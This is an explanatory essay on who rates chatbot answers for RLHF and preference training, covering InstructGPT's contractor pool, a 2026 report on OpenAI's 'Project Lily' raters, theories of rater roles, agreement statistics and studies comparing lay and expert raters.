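# Who rates chatbot answers: whether non-experts can judge them, and how the choice of raters affects training

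## How do human ratings shape a chatbot, and who gives them?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. At this stage it writes fluently but is a poor assistant, because it may continue a question instead of answering it, make up facts or become abusive. Developers therefore train it further, partly by using people's opinions of answers. Someone reads two or more answers to the same question and picks the best one. The developer collects many thousands of these choices and adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind people chose.

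A person who judges answers this way is a rater. A recorded judgement that answer A is better than answer B is a preference label. A collection of these labels is preference data, and the people who gave the labels in one dataset are its rater pool. Raters are usually not the people who asked the question, and they may know no more about its subject than the asker did. This can be a weakness, since a rater who misses an error may reward it. It is arguably also a strength, since a chatbot for the general public should perhaps learn what the general public finds helpful. How much either point matters depends partly on how a single label changes what the chatbot writes.

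### From one comparison to changed behaviour

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Before the raters compared any answers, they wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), and the model learned to imitate them.

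Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice keeps for a week in the fridge. The model produces several answers, including a curt "no" with a reason (A) and three friendly paragraphs that never clearly say yes or no (B). A rater ranks A above B. To save time, the InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine answers at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, for about 33,000 training prompts. They also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but the reward model learned only from the comparisons, which record the rater's preference but not the reason for it.

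The reward model is a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It is trained to give higher scores to the answers raters preferred than to those they rejected. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers a new set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't read any answers at this stage, but whatever they tended to reward, including mistakes, shapes the chatbot through the scores.

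The link between labels and scores is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred: rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)). If 70% of labels favour A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If 55% favour A, it is only 0.20, and an even split gives zero. Only the differences between rewards matter, because adding 10 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

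A 70% preference for the curt answer can arise in different ways. Seven raters in ten might firmly prefer it while three firmly prefer the friendly one, or all ten might find the choice close and each pick the curt answer seven times out of ten. The gap is 0.85 in both cases, and the reward model does not separately record that a minority wanted something else. With a different rater pool, the share might be 40%, and the gap would change sign. InstructGPT's developers could seldom have seen such a split in any one comparison, because most comparisons went to a single rater to save money. The reward model therefore had to learn the tendency from many similar pairs. It correctly predicted about 72% of the choices of the raters it had learned from, close to the rate at which those raters agreed with each other.

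A chatbot trained on a 55% majority generally won't give the majority's answer 55% of the time, because the last stage of training pushes for the highest reward rather than reproducing the split. Ouyang and colleagues penalized the chatbot for drifting away from the starting model, with a penalty weight of 0.02. For an objective of that form, the mathematically best chatbot multiplies the starting model's odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/0.02), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two answers. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, a gap of 0.20 makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B. A training run of finite length may not get anywhere near that optimum, and the main version of InstructGPT had an extra term in its objective to maintain its ability to predict ordinary text. Still, a narrow majority among the raters can lead the chatbot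 to give the majority's answer almost every time.

The instructions given to raters may be part of the reason InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that raters therefore favoured answers that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not run an experiment to confirm it.

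The training had a large effect. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Both the raters' comparisons and the answers they wrote themselves contributed to this effect. However, the main judges of the result came from the same team whose preferences the model had learned.

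Some developers now skip training a reward model and train the chatbot directly on the preference labels, a method called direct preference optimisation. It replaces the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with the chatbot's own probabilities, measured relative to those of the starting model. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. The raters are just as important as before, because their labels still determine which answer is treated as preferred.

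### Kinds of rater

Contracted labelers work for a developer over weeks or months, usually through a staffing firm, with written instructions and someone to ask about unclear cases. Crowdworkers take tasks through an online labour platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, are usually not experts in what they rate, and may never communicate with the researchers. The two groups can overlap. InstructGPT's raters came partly through Upwork, also an online labour platform, but OpenAI trained them and kept in touch with them as if they were staff. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers also hired and trained their own raters instead of using Mechanical Turk. They built a website for the work that let them send different comparisons to different people.

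Paid specialists rate answers in their own professional field, as when a physician rates medical advice. But the subject of an answer doesn't reliably show whether a specialist rated it. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a Guardian report that thousands of contract raters help teach Google's chatbot the right responses in areas including medicine, architecture and astrophysics, but those who rate astrophysics answers are not necessarily astrophysicists.

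Other raters are unpaid. Voters on public comparison sites such as LMArena type in a question and choose between two chatbots' answers. Chatbot users also click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on answers, and developers can use those clicks directly in training. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy (flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy or good advice) quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal.

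Finally, a developer may replace human raters with an AI judge, a language model that is typically given a written list of what counts as a good answer. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of how large developers document this part of their work, describes a growing reliance on data produced this way. A few people still write the list, but the model applies it in place of many human raters.

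Raters differ in more than skill. A contractor judges the answer to a stranger's question and must guess what the stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that what their raters thought a user intended could differ from what the user did intend, and that the raters could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. A voter or a product user knows what they wanted, but has no instructions, and nobody has tested whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one.

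### The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, to rate answers for InstructGPT. It deliberately kept the team small so that researchers could talk to the raters, who worked full-time. No major developer has since published a fuller description of the people whose ratings shaped its model.

OpenAI screened candidates in four parts. First, they flagged sensitive text (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on), and OpenAI measured how often their flags matched the researchers'. Second, they ranked several answers to a prompt by quality, and their rankings were also compared with the researchers'. Third, they wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Last, they were asked which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. Ouyang and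 colleagues say they could not legally hire by demographic group, so they used this question to try to cover a broad range of areas. They set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags and on rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but the final choice was subjective.

A test like this measures agreement with the people who set it. It is a sensible way to screen out careless workers, but it also excludes careful workers who see things differently, and the agreement rate alone can't distinguish the two. There is some evidence that the screening had little effect on the main result, which was that raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3. OpenAI hired a second group from the same two vendors without a screening test and used none of their labels in training. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original team, and its members agreed with one another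 slightly more often (77%, against 73% for the screened raters). But both groups came from the same vendors, and GPT-3 was easy to improve on because it had not been trained as an assistant. The two groups might still differ when comparing two reasonably good answers.

OpenAI sent its team of raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 responded, or roughly half. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with the rest spread over seven other countries. About three quarters were under 35. Just over half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37% had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. With 19 responses, 22% is about four people, so these figures give only a rough picture of the team. They suggest that the raters were better educated than the general public, but neither the survey nor the screening tested knowledge of medicine, law or any other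 subject. OpenAI generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which depends on raters recognizing what they don't know.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a different pool of raters, and reports that the 21 who filled in its survey were more likely to be White and American. So the typical nationality of the people teaching the model changed within two years at one company, apparently as a by-product of recruitment.

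Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they and OpenAI's customers also influenced the ratings. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons, and for most of the project those customers came off a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a rater following them could have preferred one answer in a pair during training and the other during evaluation. A preference label therefore records what a particular paid rater chose under particular instructions. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that their raters, their customers or they themselves were the right people to learn from.

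### Project Lily

In September 2026, leaked documents showed part of how OpenAI's ratings work now. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate its replies. Cox drew on instruction guides, internal chat channels, real prompts and an interview with someone who works on them.

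*Inside Project Lily*, IBTimes Australia's account of the investigation, says that a recruitment firm, Crossing Hurdles, finds at least some of the contractors and that Mercor, a company that supplies labour for AI training, pays them. One contractor said the pay was more than $50 an hour. Clubic's French account of the same investigation, *Oui, il y a vraiment des humains chez OpenAI*, says this worker is in North America and describes the rate as higher than elsewhere in data labelling. This is only one worker's pay, and others may earn more or less.

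The contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation. The user's name does not appear, and OpenAI first runs the text through a filter meant to remove personal details, though the company admits that some get through. Sometimes a summary of the user's earlier conversations with the chatbot appears above the prompt, with context such as where the person lives. The contractor writes a one-sentence summary of what the user wanted, then reads four replies from ChatGPT. According to Clubic, the contractor must note at least three ways in which the replies do or do not match the behaviour OpenAI wants, score each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), and justify the scores in writing.

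These raters have much more to go on than InstructGPT's raters did in 2022, but they are still strangers who guess the user's purpose and then judge on the user's behalf. Because they must write the purpose down, the guess is at least explicit, and a supervisor could check it.

Under the guide that Cox quotes, an excellent reply should show an understanding of the user's intent, give "helpful and accurate assistance" and be clear, natural and suitably warm. Much of the detail is about style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* lists sycophancy, a patronising tone, emojis and "AI-speak" among the faults that reviewers look for. ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found some information, but not to claim experiences it never had, such as by starting a sentence with "as a chef, I like to".

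The accounts are harder to reconcile on factual accuracy. The guide includes it in the definition of an excellent reply, and Clubic mentions special care with medical, legal and financial replies that lack sources. But Tom's Hardware reports that reviewers do not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams probably grade it. Perhaps the guide calls for accurate replies but does not expect reviewers to verify them. If so, a reviewer who follows the guide faithfully could still give a high score to a confident error that isn't obvious.

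The contractor who disclosed the pay also described the work as repetitive and complained that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict each other, according to IBTimes Australia. Scores from different months may therefore differ as much because the rules changed as because the replies did.

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models. Lily is only part of OpenAI's effort. A second article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), cites an internal document indicating that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Some of them check the others' work, in part to catch colleagues who let an AI do the rating.

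### Specialists, and what developers disclose

Developers may now look for more expertise in raters than they did in 2022, but the evidence of a general move from generalists to specialists is weak. In a statement to Cox, Mercor called its contractors experts throughout and said it hires them "for their expertise and judgement". Their pay of fifty dollars an hour also suggests that they aren't the cheapest workers available. However, a staffing company has an obvious interest in describing its workers as experts, and Mercor didn't say what they were experts in. The Lily tasks seem to require mostly good general judgement and an ear for tone. A lawyer who rates a reply about meal planning is a lay rater for that reply, meaning a rater without special knowledge of the subject.

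Developers could clear this up by publishing who their raters are, but they mostly don't. Chalkidis checked the public documentation of six families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) against ten questions, such as who set the objectives, how the company hired and prepared its raters, and whether it filtered their labels. The documents were mostly clear about the format of the ratings but contained little on how companies select and train raters, or on how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis left out Mistral, a French developer, because its documentation had almost nothing on the subject. For one model, it had only a single sentence about direct preference optimisation on "a paired feedback dataset".

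Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), who argue in *Position* for preserving disagreement between raters, draw a sharper conclusion from the same survey. They write that after 2022 the developers of major models "virtually stopped reporting" on raters' backgrounds or training. A company may still screen its raters rigorously without telling anyone. Chalkidis used documents available up to 2025, so the survey does not cover the models of 2026. But the Lily material became public through a leak, which gives little reason to think companies have become more open.

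Outside researchers cannot look up who rated a current commercial chatbot's answers, so they cannot trace its traits back to those raters. They can instead recruit their own raters or reuse public preference data, and draw inferences about commercial systems from the results. But Xu and colleagues point out that major public datasets either have one rater per comparison or merge several raters' verdicts into one, so researchers cannot use them to study how raters disagree.

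## What would make a rater's verdict correct?

How well lay raters can judge chatbot answers depends on what they are judging, and one preference label often covers several qualities at once. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter demanding their deposit back, and a rater must choose between two drafts.

The drafts may give different legal deadlines for returning the deposit. The deadline is a checkable fact, so anyone can look up the law and see which draft is right. The drafts may also differ in skilled quality, such as how well the argument would hold up in court. Nobody can look that up, but a housing lawyer who has read hundreds of these letters can probably judge it better than most people. One draft may be stern and the other friendly. The choice between them is a matter of personal taste, and the best judge is the tenant who has to sign the letter. One draft may also threaten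 to name the landlord online. Whether a chatbot should help with that is a contested value, a question on which reasonable people still disagree when they agree about the facts.

The line between taste and legal knowledge isn't sharp. A friendly letter may get the deposit back sooner, in which case the lawyer also knows something useful about tone. But the rater records only one choice, so if they pick the draft with the wrong deadline because they like its tone, the label reflects their taste accurately but is wrong as a legal judgment.

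### Three roles for raters

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) asks why a developer should take notice of its raters' judgements. Coyne describes three roles raters can have, which differ most clearly in what the developer should do when it disagrees with the raters.

In the extension role, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge tens of thousands of answers. A verdict is correct if it matches what the designers would have chosen, so the designers can overrule any label they disagree with.

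In the evidence role, raters help the designers learn either a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or what the public thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore this evidence merely because they disagree with it, but they can reasonably give less weight to a rater who is likely to be mistaken.

In the authority role, raters settle a question by deciding it, much as a legislature does. The developer should follow their decision because of whom they represent, even if it thinks the decision is bad. A single paid worker does not have this authority. According to Coyne, the raters must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer must have agreed to be bound by their decision.

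Coyne draws out what each role means in practice (the sample questions are paraphrases):

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer fits company policy better? | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with each other | The majority choice is usually enough |
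| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this answer true? | Compare them with each other | The majority choice is usually enough |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't expect agreement with the designers or between raters | Keep the percentage on each side |
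| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot be able to give this answer? | Don't expect agreement with the designers or between raters | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

If a developer wants to know how many people find a joke offensive and the answer is 60%, recording only "offensive" loses most of that information. Majority rule is easier to defend in the authority role, because people often accept a vote they lost when they expect to win others. A small group that loses every time has less reason to accept the results, and Coyne thinks such groups may need extra weight.

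One objection to the authority role is that raters can hardly have authority over a developer that writes their questions, pays them and chooses how to count their votes. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. The comparison is limited, since an agency is usually backed by law, whereas a developer could drop its rater pool after an unwelcome result. For raters to have real authority, the developer would probably need to make a public commitment that outsiders could check.

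### Matching the role to the question

Coyne recommends that developers collect a separate rating for each quality of an answer, with its own raters and procedure, instead of asking for one overall preference. Coyne would treat ratings on medical dosages as evidence about facts, ratings on offensiveness as evidence about public opinion, and ratings on political controversies as exercises of authority. For tone, Coyne favours extension, arguing that there is no objectively right tone and that the company has a property right in its product and a reputation to protect.

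The argument about tone shows that a company may choose how its chatbot talks, but the company could still choose badly. If it wants users to like the result, it has to find out what they like. Coyne suggests that raters may know customers' preferences better than the designers do, so the two roles could be mixed. For a chatbot for the general public, ordinary people are the obvious source of this knowledge, and a professional qualification adds little.

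Coyne's political example is harder. It asks whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but holds that the decision to refuse needs democratic input. A representative pool of raters could then vote for the chatbot to withhold a true answer. People who put accuracy first will think Coyne has given a factual question to the wrong raters.

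When judging an answer's quality takes skill, a rater's verdict seems to serve as evidence of that quality, so the raters should be people with the relevant skill. A housing lawyer's opinion, for example, matters because the lawyer tends to be right about what works.

Separate ratings would cost more and would leave the developer to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne concedes this but points out that a single overall preference already weights the qualities, though nobody has stated how. The question is again whether designers, evidence or public authority should determine the weights.

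### How roles conflict

Using raters as both an extension of the designers and an authority defeats the purpose of each, and Coyne calls the combination flatly inconsistent. Suppose a developer recruits a cross-section of the public to decide what its chatbot may say, then removes everyone who disagrees too often with its staff. The remaining raters no longer represent the public, so they have lost their authority. They are also a poor extension of the designers, because the developer didn't recruit them for their ability to judge as the designers would.

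Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because a rater cannot follow both the designers' opinion and the facts when the two differ. An exception is when the designers want the chatbot to match the facts or public opinion. They should then choose raters who are good at judging those things, whether or not the raters think like them. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

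Coyne reads the InstructGPT project as mainly extension, citing the screening of raters for agreement with OpenAI's researchers and Ouyang and colleagues' statement that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". This reading is reasonable but incomplete. The quoted phrase describes the second of four influences that Ouyang and colleagues list, and the first is the raters' own preferences. Raters also had to guess what the user wanted, which depends on the user rather than OpenAI.

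Coyne also finds that the project screened raters in conflicting ways. It asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which makes sense if raters know something that the researchers don't. But it also checked their flags against the researchers' own, which could penalize candidates for that knowledge. The instructions told raters to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne argues that they didn't specify by whose standard. One rater might apply company policy, another their own conscience and a third their guess at public opinion. Coyne suggests that this kind of vagueness may partly explain why raters in many projects agree so little, though nobody has tested the idea.

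Coyne's main example of the evidence role is an Anthropic project that Bai and colleagues described in *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2022). According to Coyne, they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their dialogues and did not filter them by agreement, hoping that the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. They also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which in Coyne's view diluted the crowdworkers' judgement with the researchers'.

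It is less clear that Bai and colleagues saw their raters as evidence of anything. Their stated goal was to test training techniques, not to define helpfulness. They may have let raters use their own definitions simply because any reasonable one would do for the test.

Confusion about roles can also mislead the public. A company might say that ordinary people decided how its chatbot behaves even though it had picked raters who shared its views. Some of the blame for any harm would then seem to fall on people who never had control, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

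### What agreement can and cannot show

Developers often check raters by comparing them with each other. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same answer. Two people who flip coins agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 70% is less impressive than it sounds. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

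If two raters each pick answers A and B equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. An agreement rate of 70% then gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction is larger when raters choose one option much more often than the other. If two raters each mark 80% of answers harmless and the rest harmful, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06.

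Even good raters often disagree. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time are both right on 64% of comparisons and both wrong on 4%, so they agree only 68% of the time. If the right answer is A as often as B, their kappa is 0.36. Two raters who ignore the content and each independently pick the longer answer 80% of the time also agree 68% of the time, and their kappa is the same if the longer answer is A as often as B. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa can therefore distinguish competent raters from raters who share a bad habit.

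InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and the raters made independent errors at the same rate, that would mean each was right about 84% of the time. The agreement rate would be the same if each were wrong about 84% of the time. That is far-fetched for the project as a whole, but less so for a kind of question that most people get wrong.

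When one of two answers is correct and two raters choose differently, exactly one of them is wrong. Two raters who disagree on 30% of such comparisons must therefore have got at least 15% of their labels wrong. Their error rate could be much higher, because raters can also agree on the wrong answer, so high agreement doesn't prove that they are right about a fact.

Raters can disagree about a matter of personal taste without any of them being wrong. If half want a stern letter and half want a friendly one, all of them may have reported their taste accurately. The even split is then the main finding, and a developer might respond by letting users choose the tone. Retraining the raters or dropping the dissenters to raise agreement would hide the split without changing what users want. Disagreement about a contested value may also reflect real differences, and using more careful raters would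 not necessarily remove it.

Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish errors, such as careless labelling or a misread instruction, from legitimate variation. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2025) of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely due to error. This suggests that much of the disagreement wasn't just carelessness. But the remaining labels could still be factually wrong, because a rater can sincerely believe a false medical claim without being careless or misreading an instruction.

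Asking the same people again would help to separate these cases. Someone who picks the stern letter today and again next week probably has a firm preference, but someone who switches to the friendly one may not. Repetition will not expose a false belief that a rater holds consistently. To detect that, the developer needs questions with verified answers.

### When more raters help

A developer who collects several labels for each comparison can go with the majority. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, review the mathematical conditions under which this works. The best-known result comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher and mathematician. He assumed that one of two options is correct and that voters choose independently, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises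 toward 100% as voters are added.

If three raters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. A majority of three is therefore right about 65% of the time. A majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Matching one expert who is right 80% of the time would take 17 of these raters, which could still be worthwhile if experts are expensive.

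All of this depends on raters making mistakes independently. If some feature of a wrong answer makes it look trustworthy and lowers each rater's chance of judging it correctly to 40%, a majority vote of 11 raters will be right only about 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2%. Adding raters helps cancel out their separate mistakes, but it also makes a shared mistake almost certain to win the vote.

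A real set of comparisons would contain both kinds. If 30% have a misleading feature and 70% do not, a single rater is right 54% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). A majority of 11 is right 60% of the time and a majority of 101 about 69%, but adding more raters cannot raise this above 70%. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this limit in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by saying that the group "cannot beat the facts". Someone who looked only at the rise from 54% to 69% might miss that the majority of 101 is wrong on nearly all the misleading comparisons.

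Raters can make the same mistake without meeting or copying each other. According to the encyclopedia entry, voters who cast secret ballots can still err together because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same way of looking at a problem. Raters in one pool read the same instructions and answers. If OpenAI's advice to reward epistemic humility did lead InstructGPT's raters to favour hedging, hiring more people and giving them the same advice would not have helped. A shared chat room can correct individual misunderstandings, but it can also spread one researcher's mistake to everyone.

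Much the same applies when each comparison has a single label, as most did for InstructGPT. Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out across similar comparisons, but the reward model learns a mistake that most raters make as if it were a real preference.

Condorcet's calculation assumes that a question has a correct answer. The encyclopedia entry notes that questions of taste may not have one, and that philosophers dispute whether moral questions do. However, what most of a chatbot's intended users prefer is a fact, even if no single user's preference is right or wrong. A developer can estimate it by polling, and a random sample of 1,000 users would usually give a figure within about three percentage points of the true one. The sample must be random because the people who are easy to recruit may have different tastes from the intended users. If 60% of intended users prefer the friendly letter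 but only 40% of people on the developer's labour platform do, recruiting more raters from that platform gives a more precise estimate of the 40%, even if every rater reports their own taste correctly.

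## How often do non-experts agree with experts?

A common test of lay raters is to have experts judge the same answers and count how often the two groups agree. That figure needs to be compared with how often experts agree with each other. If lay raters and a second expert both match the first expert on 70% of comparisons, the test shows no advantage from expertise. If the second expert matches the first on 90%, the lay raters are probably missing something. Studies don't always include this comparison, and "expert" can mean a company's own researchers or graduate students using a search engine.

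### Short labelling tasks

The best evidence in favour of crowdworkers predates chatbots. In *Cheap and Fast*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label short texts that already had reference labels, mostly from experts. They collected ten labels for each item in five tasks, then averaged them or took a majority vote.

| Task | Items | Ten crowdworkers combined | Benchmark |
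|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 100 | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | Correlation of 0.95 with earlier ratings | 0.96 in a previous study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 90% correct | Experts agree 91% to 96% of the time |
| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 94% correct | None for this version of the task |
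| Pick the right meaning of "president" | 177 | 99% correct | 98% for the best software |

On the headlines, a single crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of only 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match. Matching one expert took four crowdworkers on average, but it took nine for surprise, and ten weren't enough for fear. In the "president" task, the crowdworkers' vote differed from the reference label only once, when nine out of ten correctly rejected a label that described the Egyptian president as the head of a company.

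Workers could judge these items from a sentence or a paragraph, without professional knowledge. Many chatbot answers are harder to judge, and so are some labelling tasks. Results were less encouraging in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where crowdworkers labelled small samples of text from 14 papers. Their agreement with human coders averaged 0.20 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. AI models averaged 0.33 and came closer to the human coders than the crowdworkers did for 11 of the 14 papers. Both averages are low, so part of the difficulty may lie in the labelling schemes rather than in the workers.

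### When the researchers are the experts

OpenAI's summarization project used its own researchers as the standard. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that raters agreed with researchers on 77% of a subset of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The standard errors are 2 and 4 percentage points, so the two rates don't clearly differ.

In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. This time the team trained its raters to agree with its judgments, checked their agreement throughout and gave them regular feedback. The 77% agreement is therefore evidence that hired raters can learn a team's standard, as Coyne's extension role requires, but not that untrained people share that standard. Leaving out the raters who agreed less often did not make the reward model more accurate.

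Trained raters could still prefer a summary that contained a mistake. One example that the researchers picked out as difficult was a post by a woman anxious about shopping for her wedding dress. Four of seven raters chose a summary that wrongly said she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other three chose an accurate summary that missed the gist of her post. The researchers saw this as a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, and it is hard to say which group was wrong.

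People often cite a lower agreement rate, about 63%, between crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers in Bai and colleagues' project. A lower rate would make sense, because that project did not filter its crowdworkers by agreement. But open-ended conversations are probably also harder to compare than short summaries, so better rater training may explain only part of the difference.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

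Visitors to LMArena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, vote on chatbots' answers. In their paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked the quality of these votes using a random sample of 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo, the site's top-ranked model at the time, and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

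The experts were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, who were told to check facts carefully using a search engine and other sources. Each comparison took them three to five minutes. Chiang and colleagues don't describe them as specialists in the questions' subjects, so the test mostly compares ordinary voters with educated people who looked things up.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | The two experts |
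|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They say the experts disagreed with each other mostly because some questions have no single right answer. They attribute the voters' somewhat lower agreement with the experts mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

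These agreement rates look less impressive after correcting for chance, because GPT-4-Turbo won most comparisons no matter who judged them. Against Llama-2-13B, voters chose it 81.2% of the time and the first expert 89.4%. Two people who picked winners at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), slightly more than the 72.8% observed. If every comparison counts as a win or a loss, chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between voters and experts ranges from about −0.1 to 0.4 across the four pairings. Between the two experts, it is about 0.5 for the Llama-2-13B comparisons and 0.2 for the GPT-3.5-Turbo ones. Ties would change these estimates, and the sample is small. Still, the high raw agreement seems to come largely from GPT-4-Turbo being much better than its opponents. Voters did identify the better model both times, but that is weak evidence that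 any particular vote was right.

Surge AI was much harsher. It reviewed 500 votes from the site, disagreed with 52% of them, and headed the result "52% Wrong". Surge sells expert ratings to AI developers, so it stands to gain if they lose faith in free public votes. The figure could still be right, but outsiders can't check it because Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them again, whether those people could see how the public had voted, or how often they agreed with one another.

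Surge describes two of the disputed votes and has a good case in both. One voter preferred an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. The other preferred an answer that misplaced a line in *The Wizard of Oz*. But Surge disputed about 260 votes, and two examples can't show how many of the rest were factual errors rather than differences of taste.

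A disagreement rate of 52% is also suspiciously high, because a voter choosing between A and B by coin flip would disagree with Surge about half the time. The site also lets people vote for a tie or say that both answers are bad. If Surge counted a tie as a disagreement whenever it preferred one answer, even careful raters might differ from it this often. In the largest comparison of crowdworkers and experts described here, two experts disagreed with each other half the time.

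### "Whose Gold?"

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares expert and non-expert ratings in the public dataset MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts rated each comparison on a five-point scale. The experts had passed a screening for knowledge of the subject, but MultiPref's creators call them "expert" crowdworkers, so they may differ less in expertise from the ordinary crowdworkers than a practising doctor would.

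The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons. Each group had only two raters, so a disagreement leaves no majority, and the group's verdict depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Jha therefore focuses on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

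Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because comparisons on which raters agree are probably easier than average. Across the whole dataset, the share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties are broken. The 2.5% figure comes from treating every split pair as a tie, which divides the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 comparisons instead of the 2,885 on which raters agreed.

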